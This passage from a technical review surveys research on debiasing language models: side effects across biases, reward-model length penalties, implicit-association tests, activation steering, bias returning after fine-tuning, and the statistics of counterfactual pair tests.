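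A lower combined score doesn't always mean more bias. Suppose a model starts with language ability $L = 90$ and stereotype preference $S = 60$, for a score of 72. If debiasing lowers $S$ to 58 but also lowers $L$ to 80, the score falls to 67 even though the model is less biased. Language ability did fall in seven of the ten models. Chand and colleagues also looked at stereotype preference separately and found that in many runs it fell for the targeted bias but rose for another.

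However, the methods often failed to reduce even the bias they targeted. BiasEdit reduced stereotype preference for that bias in 72.5% of runs, while the other methods did so in only 35% to 45%. The study is therefore better evidence that these interventions are unreliable than that reducing one bias generally worsens another.

### Why the results conflict

Both sides explain their results in terms of overlapping representations. Lu and colleagues use overlap to explain why other biases fell, and Chand and colleagues use it to explain why other biases rose. A linear example shows how overlap can do either. Suppose changing a person's religion in the prompt shifts the activation by $d$, and the model's output depends on the activation through weights $w$. The effect on the output is $w \cdot d$. Removing a gender direction $u$ of length 1 changes this effect to

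$$w \cdot d - (w \cdot u)(d \cdot u).$$

Let $u = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that religion and gender overlap. If $w = (1, 1)$, the edit reduces the religious effect from 1.4 to 0.8. If $w = (-0.5, 1)$, the edit increases it from 0.5 to 0.8, because the part it removes had been partly cancelling the rest. Overlap therefore makes side effects likely, but they can either reduce or increase religious bias.

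Different benchmarks explain only part of why Chand and colleagues disagree with Lu and colleagues. The combined score that Chand and colleagues use does not explain the disagreement, because unlearning would still look successful on it. Converting the unlearning results to that score, using the overall language score for each type of bias, gives an increase from 73 to 77 for race and from 79 to 84 for religion.

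The difference in scoring matters more for *BiasFreeBench*, where a model that always chose the anti-stereotype would score perfectly despite having a combined score of zero. The benchmark can therefore make overcorrection look like successful transfer.

The interventions also differ. The unlearning study and *BiasFreeBench* trained the model, while three of the four methods in *No Free Lunch* edited activations or added an instruction. Training on gender could help other groups even if removing a gender direction does not. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that counterfactual data augmentation works well on some datasets and categories but generalises poorly to others. Developers cannot yet reliably predict which untargeted groups will benefit, so they have to measure each one.

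### Bias substitution in reward models

Correcting a reward model can also cause one bias to replace another. Reward models often favour long answers, so a developer might subtract a penalty for length:

$$r - \lambda \frac{n}{100},$$

where $r$ is the original reward, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 8$, deleting a 25-token caveat adds 2 points to an answer's reward, whether or not the caveat was needed.

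*Reward Bias Substitution* tested this penalty by training Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using four runs at each of three strengths. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the penalty at its highest strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
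| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those questions and answer length would have missed this. Training without the penalty affected neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both problems.

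Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, although a length penalty might favour answers that endorse the user. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people asking whether they had behaved badly, those that endorsed the person were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the question. A correlation between two biases therefore doesn't guarantee that correcting one will increase the other.

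The paper also proves a limit on how developers can check such corrections. Developers normally test a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Training then moves the language model towards answers with high rewards, which may be unlike those in the test set. The same test results can therefore fit a successful correction, a new bias or an overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. Developers can distinguish these outcomes by training one language model with the correction and one without it, then comparing their answers, provided they also measure the other biases. The paper reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to do this.

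These experiments cover length, confidence and sycophancy, not race or gender. In the linear hiring model, refitting without names increased the weight on the applicant's college, which shows how demographic bias could shift to another feature in a similar way. Nobody has yet run the corresponding experiment with a demographic correction to a reward model.

### Explicit judgments and word associations

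A debiased model may treat groups equally when it judges statements about them but still associate them with different things. Explicit tests measure these judgments. For example, the model might rate how strongly it agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In an implicit test, which measures the associations, the model receives the words and decides which to pair together, without being asked for an opinion about either group.

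Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, based their version on the Implicit Association Test for people. The human test measures how quickly someone sorts words when, for example, "flower" and "pleasant" share a key. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues ask it to write one of two group words next to each item on a list. In one test, GPT-4 had to label seven science subjects and seven arts subjects "boy" or "girl". It gave "girl" to five arts and two science subjects, and "boy" to five science and two arts subjects. The score is

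$$\frac{\text{arts subjects labelled girl}}{\text{all labelled girl}} + \frac{\text{science subjects labelled boy}}{\text{all labelled boy}} - 1 = \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 = 0.43.$$

A score of 1 means that every label fits the stereotype, 0 means no association, and −1 means that every label contradicts it.

GPT-4 did well on explicit tests. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, it correctly replied that there was not enough information 98% of the time. But when it had to label words "white" or "black", it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black". Across eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared in the association tests. Similarly, *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked explicitly, but usually paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English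 and Spanish.

### How alignment can increase implicit bias

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They wrote matching explicit and implicit prompts that paired "black" and "white" with negative or positive traits, guilt or innocence, and weapons or harmless objects.

| Test | Unbiased value | Before alignment | After alignment |
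|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment removed most of the explicit bias but nearly tripled the implicit bias, from 14 to 41 points above the unbiased value. The explicit test alone would have shown only the improvement.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours rather than races when the context is ambiguous, so its training against racist answers has no effect. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying its activations for these words into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, activations from the implicit test shifted the answer towards colour, almost exactly as those from prompts explicitly about colour did. Activations from names such as DeShawn and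 Jake shifted it towards race. In the model before alignment, none of these activations had much effect.

They then tried to make the aligned 8B model more likely to treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. In one experiment, they replaced its activations for the two words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced the share of stereotypical pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples of interpreting ambiguous uses of the two words as references to race. That reduced the share to 42.4%, slightly below the unbiased value.

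Fine-tuning only the early layers worked just as well. It also reduced agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%. The model then failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning and 16.8% after fine-tuning all layers.

The activation experiment is better evidence for Sun and colleagues' explanation, although its effect was smaller. The fine-tuning examples also contained statements about workplace discrimination, so they may have taught the model to be careful about race as well as to notice it. The 8B model still had a lot of explicit bias after alignment, so it didn't show the contrast they had found in the 70B model.

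The original test may also not measure racial bias. If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "agony" may reflect phrases such as "a black mood" more than beliefs about Black people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. When they used names instead, the aligned 70B model made the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time, below the unbiased 50%. The rise to 91.4% therefore doesn't show that alignment made the model more biased against people it recognises as Black.

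### Both kinds of bias during training

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of human preferences for harmless answers, and tested them for explicit and implicit bias every 100 steps. In the implicit test, the model filled two blanks in a sentence, for example by matching one name with "good" and another with "bad". In the explicit test, it rated its agreement with a completed sentence that named the groups.

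Explicit bias fell as training continued, almost to zero in the 3B model, while implicit bias stayed stable. This supports the view that alignment can fix explicit judgments without changing associations, but it doesn't reproduce the rise in implicit bias reported in *Aligned but Blind*. The models here were much smaller, and DPO on one dataset is only part of what Meta does to align its models.

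Zhao and colleagues also tested six larger models. The table shows how often three of them gave a stereotypical answer.

| Model | Gender and occupation, implicit | Gender and occupation, explicit | Race, implicit | Race, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 26% | 37% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 55% | 32% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89% | 53% | 46% | 1% |

The implicit and explicit columns have different baselines. A model that picks two of ten names at random, with five names from each group, will match the stereotype in $\frac{5}{10} \times \frac{5}{9}$, or 28%, of cases. If it always picks one name from each group but in random order, it will match in 50%. The gender results are far above both figures, but the race results fall between them and so are weak evidence of racial bias. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that names produce much less implicit racial bias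 than the words "black" and "white".

### Reasoning before answering

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) report that reasoning can reduce implicit bias. They used the word-labelling test with 15 stereotypes and scored it from −1 to 1, much as Bai and colleagues did.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
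|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because it compares the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off. The GPT result compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in ways besides reasoning. Llama had no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step.

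They then tested neutral words that tend to appear in positive or negative contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it doesn't simply make models rely less on which words occur together. It may help some models recognise a social stereotype and avoid it. Consistent with this, reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, and almost none on skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many other meanings.

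### Whether associations predict decisions

Implicit bias matters less if it has no effect on what a model does for its users. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the human test reveals hidden attitudes or mainly reflects which things a person has often encountered together. The second interpretation seems natural for a language model, which learns from patterns in text. The test also forces the model to pair words without any relevant evidence. A model might use word associations for this but ignore them when it reads a résumé.

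Bai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question. They asked the same eight models to make decisions related to each stereotype. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive position. Across all models, decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group significantly more than half the time, and the association test predicted these decisions better than an older measure based on word embeddings.

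But these decisions closely resemble the association test. Bai and colleagues designed them to match the stereotypes, and each one makes the model divide two options between two people. They chose this format because research on people suggests that implicit bias affects comparisons more than separate judgments. The biases were weaker in decisions than in associations. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but their decisions were not more biased, so ranking models by their association scores could be misleading.

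In hiring tests that assessed applicants separately, most of the newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* favoured Black applicants, as did the models that Karvonen and Marks tested. The association between "black" and unpleasant words would suggest the opposite bias. These studies mostly used different models from the association tests, so they don't rule out a connection, but they do show that a developer can't infer even the direction of a hiring bias from word associations. Measuring word associations and decisions about separately assessed applicants in the same model, before and after debiasing on counterfactual pairs, would show whether the two change together.

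## Evidence from inside the model

Equal outputs on counterfactual pairs don't show whether a bias is gone or hidden, so researchers also examine the model's internal states, using three main tests.

| Test | Method | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a classifier to predict race or gender from the activations | The attribute is readable |
| Intervention | Change the activations and see whether the answer changes | Later layers respond to that change |
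| Further training | Fine-tune the debiased model on biased data | The model can acquire the bias, or regain it |

### Word vectors after debiasing

The idea that debiasing might only hide a bias became widely known through work on word vectors. Older language systems represented each word by one fixed vector, and researchers measured the gender bias of a word $w$ as

$$w \cdot (\text{he} - \text{she}).$$

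A 2016 method removed the gender direction from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition. A 2018 method trained new vectors with most of the gender information in the last coordinate, which users could then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors of these words into two clusters, without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words to predict the direction of the original bias, and tested it on 4,000 others. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

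| Test | 2016 method, before | After | 2018 method, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classification | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |

Removing one direction barely changes most distances between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé classifier trained on these vectors could therefore learn to prefer one cluster of words over another without using any explicitly gendered word.

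Some of the clustering is legitimate. The most female-biased words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", which any vectors that preserve their meaning will probably keep together. Gonen and Goldberg showed that the debiased vectors still contained gender stereotypes, but they didn't test whether those stereotypes changed any system's decisions.

### A readable attribute may be unused

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, probed RoBERTa's activations on people's biographies. Compression, which is higher when gender is easier to extract from the activations, was 10.1 in the original RoBERTa, 4.1 after fine-tuning to predict occupations, and 5.6 in a RoBERTa with random weights. An untrained network can't have learned any stereotypes, but its activations still carry traces of words like "she". Probing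 results therefore need to be compared with a baseline like this one, and even a result above the baseline only shows that the information is present.

Orgad and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of a frozen RoBERTa, using data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the classifier recognised women than men, and correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. The correlation was only 0.15, although RoBERTa's activations had not changed.

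Debiasing that leaves gender readable from a model's activations has been called superficial, because another classifier could still use that information. That is a good reason to test the activations before reusing them for a new task. But if the claim is only about the debiased classifier's predictions, the bias in those predictions could be gone even though gender is still readable.

A model's internal associations can contradict its output. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models that process images and text represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers internally as female, but some or most of them output "male" when forced to choose a gender for an ambiguous input.

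To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers have to change the model's representation of it. If equalising the representation of race narrows an existing racial gap, as affine concept editing did in realistic hiring prompts, the model was probably using race. If there is no gap, researchers can only strengthen the racial signal and see whether a gap appears, but that result is harder to interpret.

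### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a case with almost no gap in approval rates. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a Black-associated or White-associated name. Gemma-3 12B approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, favouring the application with the White-associated name in 12 and the one with the Black-associated name in 10.

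Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the model's activation for the White applicant from its activation for the Black applicant at the last token of each prompt. They averaged these differences at each layer to get a vector $\mu$. Its length grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as the model amplifying race and then suppressing it at the end.

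The racial difference grew roughly in step with the activations as a whole. It was about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where it started to grow, and near the end of the model, where it peaked.

#### Steering by layer and direction

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they replaced each activation $h$ at a chosen layer with

$$h + d\,\alpha\,\mu,$$

where $d$ is $+1$ to steer towards the Black average and $-1$ to steer towards the White average, and $\alpha$ is the strength, up to 40. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 White applicants. Steering these towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24 reversed almost all the approvals at full strength. The same method had little effect in early or late layers.

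The effect also depended on the direction of steering. Steering approved Black applicants towards the White average changed few decisions, as did steering denied applicants of either group towards the other group's average. If the model simply scored Black applicants lower, steering denied Black applicants towards the White average should have led it to approve some of them, unless their scores were too far below the threshold.

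Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at a strength of only $\alpha = 10$. They conclude that the late layers still carry racial information that can affect the decision. But the late vectors are much longer, so the same $\alpha$ produces a larger change.

Length also complicates their placebo test, which used vectors from pairs of names within one racial group. These vectors reversed far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much of the effect comes from direction.

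Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two groups equally but represented them differently. In Qwen, steering worked best in later layers and on decisions about Black applicants, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the output incoherent, so the test was inconclusive.

#### Prompts that bring out a gap

Another experiment changed only the prompt. A different language model searched for instructions that would make Gemma biased without openly asking for discrimination. Tripathy and Buckmann ran the search four times and tested the best prompt from each run on 500 new pairs.

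| Search | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% |

Equal treatment on the standard application did not carry over to these prompts. The first two included an instruction to consider the applicant's name, which comes close to requesting the bias. The result is still better evidence than the steering, because the model reached these decisions by reading text.

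None of this shows that training suppressed an earlier bias in mortgage decisions. Pretrained Gemma approved every application, so it had no racial gap in approvals to suppress.

### Steering beyond the model's normal states

At a strength of 40, the change to Gemma's activations was 40 times the average difference between the two groups, and about 40% of the size of a typical activation. A change this large can put a model into states that no prompt would produce. Changing the name itself had almost no effect on approvals.

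Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem with a small network that chooses between A and B. It adds the outputs of three units and answers A if the total is positive. One of the units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The natural activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for B. This unit outputs 0 for all four, so it does not affect the decision for any of them.

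The difference between the average activations for A and B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the unit now outputs $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$. The other two units output 0, so the answer changes to A entirely because of a unit that natural inputs never activate. Someone who saw only the changed answer would wrongly conclude that they had found how the network normally tells A from B.

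Grant and colleagues found that common interventions on real models, including mean-difference vectors and distributed alignment search, often produce activations outside the natural range. This can be harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. But the same edit can have no effect in one context and change the answer in another, so it needs testing on varied prompts.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared the size of effective steering vectors with the size of natural changes in a model's activations. Shih and colleagues chose settings in which steering worked well. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt gave examples of the task with the answers shuffled, and steering had to restore the correct behaviour. The natural change is the difference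 between a model's activations on this prompt and on the same prompt with the answers in the right order. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect.

#### Controls for steering

An obvious control is to steer with random vectors of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two more controls: directions calculated from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the real ones do. The real directions increased the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124, while all three controls stayed near zero. But random vectors can also have effects. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), they made some models drift from Chinese into English, so a steering effect should be compared with the effect of random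 vectors rather than with zero.

Researchers can also measure how unusual the edited activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, calculates

$$D = \sqrt{(a-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-m)},$$

where $a$ is the edited activation, and $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. This is the distance from the average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The library flags edits with $D$ above 2.

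A more demanding test is whether the model's later computation uses the edited value according to its meaning. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the models' internal representation of that state. In two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. In a similar test for hiring, researchers could edit the representation of race and check whether the model's guess about the applicant's ethnicity changes while its summary of the qualifications stays the same.

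### An audit within the normal range

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) limit the strength of steering. They first move each activation to a neutral point along the direction for gender or race, then add $\lambda v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 1. They scale $v$ so that this range matches how strongly the model associates ordinary texts with either group.

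In one test, four models judged whether loan applicants were bad credit risks. The table shows the effect of female gender on the predicted chance of bad credit, in percentage points. The steering columns show results for vectors from two datasets. They give the change from neutral to the feminine end of the range, so the change from masculine to feminine would be about twice as large.

| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
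|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

A pair test that changed only the stated gender would have found little bias in Llama, and bias in Fin-Llama3 in the opposite direction to the steering result. When names signaled gender instead, the bias matched the direction of the steering result in every model. This is the most convincing evidence that the steering result doesn't just come from putting the model in an unnatural state, because the same bias appears when the model reads an ordinary application.

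Steering also barely changed how much the models relied on other facts, such as credit history. On a scale from 0 to 1, the importance of the main variables changed by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 when names were added. In simulated university admissions and medical questions, steering revealed little bias in most models.

The results for criminal convictions are harder to trust. Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 percentage points more often than speakers of mainstream English, but stating that the speaker was Black instead of White lowered convictions by 14.7 points. Steering towards the Black end of the range raised convictions by 19.7 points with one vector but by only 4.6 with another, and no text-based test confirms the larger figure. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the two vectors differ because they come from different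 layers and have different scales.

### When bias returns after fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues tested whether debiasing lasts after new training on biased data. They froze the debiased RoBERTa models and retrained only the final classification layer on the original biographies, in which some occupations were mostly male and others mostly female. The table uses the same correlation measure as before, where 0 means that errors don't follow the gender balance of occupations.

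| Original fine-tuning data | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Balancing the data initially reduced the bias most, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared. The improvement from deleting names and gendered words looks more durable, though on this measure it was small to begin with.

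Counterfactual augmentation did better on a different task, linking pronouns to people in a sentence. Without debiasing, the models scored 6.6 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data reduced this gap to 2.3 points, which is 65% smaller. After both kinds of model were retrained on the original data, the gap was 6.1 points without augmentation and 3.7 points with it, a difference of about 40%.

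Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, fine-tuned all of a debiased BERT instead of only its last layer. They varied the share of fine-tuning sentences with female words from 0% to 100%. The model usually became more biased than it was after debiasing, and seldom less. Its StereoSet score peaked at about 55, where 50 is ideal. Smaller fine-tuning sets led to less bias. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed about whether debiasing lasts partly because the result depends so much on the bias in the fine-tuning data.

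Changing very few of a model's parameters can also bring bias back. Tripathy and Buckmann trained 5,888 of Gemma's 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs of mortgage applications, with a loss that rewarded denying Black applicants and leaving decisions about White applicants unchanged. The model soon discriminated consistently on new applications.

New learning could explain all of these results. The training data contained a bias or rewarded one, so even a model with no hidden bias might have acquired it. This is especially clear for the mortgage experiment, since any model that can tell the two sets of names apart could probably learn to deny applicants with names from one set. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, the retrained layer learned from biased examples, so its bias doesn't have to be a remnant of the old one.

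Evidence from model components is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that the attention heads contributing to gender bias differed between the original, debiased and fine-tuned models, which suggests that the old mechanism did not simply become active again. However, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* trained weight changes that reduced bias in pretrained models and found that they also worked in instruction-tuned versions, so some of the original mechanism seems to survive ordinary fine-tuning.

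### Comparing with a model that never had the bias

Separating recovery from new learning requires a second model that never had the bias. Researchers train both models on the same biased data and compare how quickly the bias appears. If the debiased model needs $n_D$ examples to reach a given gap and the never-biased model needs $n_N$, the saving is

$$1 - \frac{n_D}{n_N}.$$

If the debiased model needs 100 examples to relearn the bias and the never-biased model needs 400 to learn it, the debiased model needs 75% fewer, which suggests that some of the old bias remained. If both need 400, the return of the bias is not evidence that any of it remained.

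This control seems to be missing from research on social bias, but Kaleem (2026) uses it for facts in *Compared to What? Calibrating Machine-Unlearning Diagnostics with Present, Absent and Suppressed Anchors*. Kaleem taught small language models the birthplaces of invented people, then used several methods to make the models forget some of these facts. For comparison, he trained other models without those facts. He also made models in which the facts were certainly still present, by freezing the lower layers and training only the upper ones to stop giving the answers.

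Kaleem scored each test on how well it distinguishes a model from one that never learned the facts, from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For the models with hidden facts, tests of their answers scored only 0.51 to 0.58, but probes scored 0.81 to 0.91. Kaleem also retrained each model on half of the forgotten facts and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half. This relearning test scored 0.65 to 0.80.

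Probing and relearning gave conflicting results for RMU, a standard forgetting method. In Qwen3 0.6B, probes scored 0.50 to 0.54, which suggested the facts were gone, but relearning scored 0.82. A probe's failure to find facts is therefore weak evidence that they were removed.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that a bias is gone either. *UNO* (2025) made image generators forget a category of images, then retrained them on a few examples. With handwritten digits, they all regained the category less than a model that had never learned it, but with faces, they all regained it more. Forgetting can apparently make a model resist relearning, so a debiased model might also be slow to regain a bias it still partly retains.

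A fair comparison for social bias would be difficult to arrange. The debiased and never-biased models should start with the same gap and the same general ability, and race should be equally readable in both. Otherwise, the debiased model might learn faster only because it distinguishes the groups better. It is also hard to find a never-biased language model, because ordinary pretraining text contains social biases.

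Researchers could avoid this problem by creating an artificial bias. They could train one copy of a model to favour graduates of two fictional colleges, then debias it. A second copy would learn about the colleges and receive the same debiasing, but would never learn to favour their graduates. Researchers would then train both copies to favour graduates of the first college and test them on the second. If the bias towards the second college returned in the first copy but did not appear in the other, the new training data could not easily explain it, because they contained nothing about that college.

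## Tests that separate removal from suppression

A language model may change its answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. To test whether a debiased model still responds to race or gender, a developer first has to know how much of any measured difference is noise.

### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the paraphrase result, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

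Changing the gender in a text also changes its words, and the model may react to either change. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each gender swap with a paraphrase of the original prompt, written by a language model, that changes about the same share of tokens. Matching matters because larger edits flip the model's answer more often. On a yes/no question about whether patients could manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase increased from 5% to 60%.

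Let $p_i$ be an original prompt, $p_i'$ the version with the gender swapped and $p_i''$ the paraphrase. If $D$ measures how far apart the model's outputs on two prompts are, the excess effect of the swap is

$$\Delta_i = D(p_i, p_i') - D(p_i, p_i'').$$

If gender matters no more than wording, the average of $\Delta_i$ will be close to zero.

Yang and colleagues used this baseline to repeat a published test of medical triage. The test used 100 patient descriptions, three yes/no questions and four kinds of edit, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the language more hesitant or more colourful. With two models and five measures, this made 120 statistical tests. Only 5 were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender. Variation between repeated answers to the same prompt would have been a misleading baseline, because 12 of the 14 effects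 that exceeded it disappeared when compared with paraphrases.

This doesn't prove the models ignore gender. A hundred descriptions are too few to detect small effects, and a paraphrase that changes the meaning makes the baseline too high. With more data, the same approach found a bias. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

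### Signed gaps and probabilities

That bias hardly affected the model's answers. The gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did, because the model was nearly certain about most biographies. Lowering the log-odds of "professor" by 0.5 reduces a 50% chance to 38%, but if the log-odds start at 15, the chance stays above 99.999%.

Flip rates also don't show which way decisions change. Suppose a developer tests a hiring model on 1,000 applications. Paraphrasing flips 141 decisions, and replacing a White-associated name with a Black-associated one flips 149, a rate of 14.9% whichever way they flip. If 75 of those 149 go from yes to no and 74 from no to yes, the signed gap is 0.1 percentage points and the name looks like one more source of noise. If 110 go from yes to no and 39 from no to yes, the gap is 7.1 points, about six times its standard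 error.

Because opposite biases cancel out in a signed gap, it helps to have an unsigned measure of probabilities as well. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

where $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$ are the model's probabilities for answer $k$ on the two prompts. If the chance of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the divergence is 0.05, although the most likely answer is the same. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures like this reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates nearly always missed. However, they require the model's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and they don't suit free text.

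Flips can also exaggerate a change when a decision is close, because a shift from just 51% to 49% reverses the more likely answer. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) examined which pronouns six open models used for people with particular physical traits. Changing the style of the prompt affected the models' choice of pronoun more than it affected the underlying probabilities.

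Probabilities are especially useful after debiasing because a bias too small to change decisions on the test prompts may change them on other prompts, such as those in which an employer tells the model to be more selective.

### How many pairs a test needs

For yes/no decisions, each pair contributes $+1$, $-1$ or $0$ to the signed gap. Let $g$ be the true gap and $d$ the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ. The variance of one pair's result is $d - g^2$, and the number of pairs needed is approximately

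$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d - g^2}{g^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Suppose 10% of pairs disagree, with 6% favouring one group and 4% the other. The gap is 2 points, and

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.10 - 0.0004}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}950.$$

Detecting a 1-point gap would take about 7,800 pairs. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

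The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 1,950 pairs come from 50 résumés with 39 pairs of names each, and results for the same résumé have a correlation of 0.05, the variance is $1 + 38 \times 0.05 = 2.9$ times as large. The test is as informative as one with about 670 independent pairs. Adding résumés would help more than adding names.

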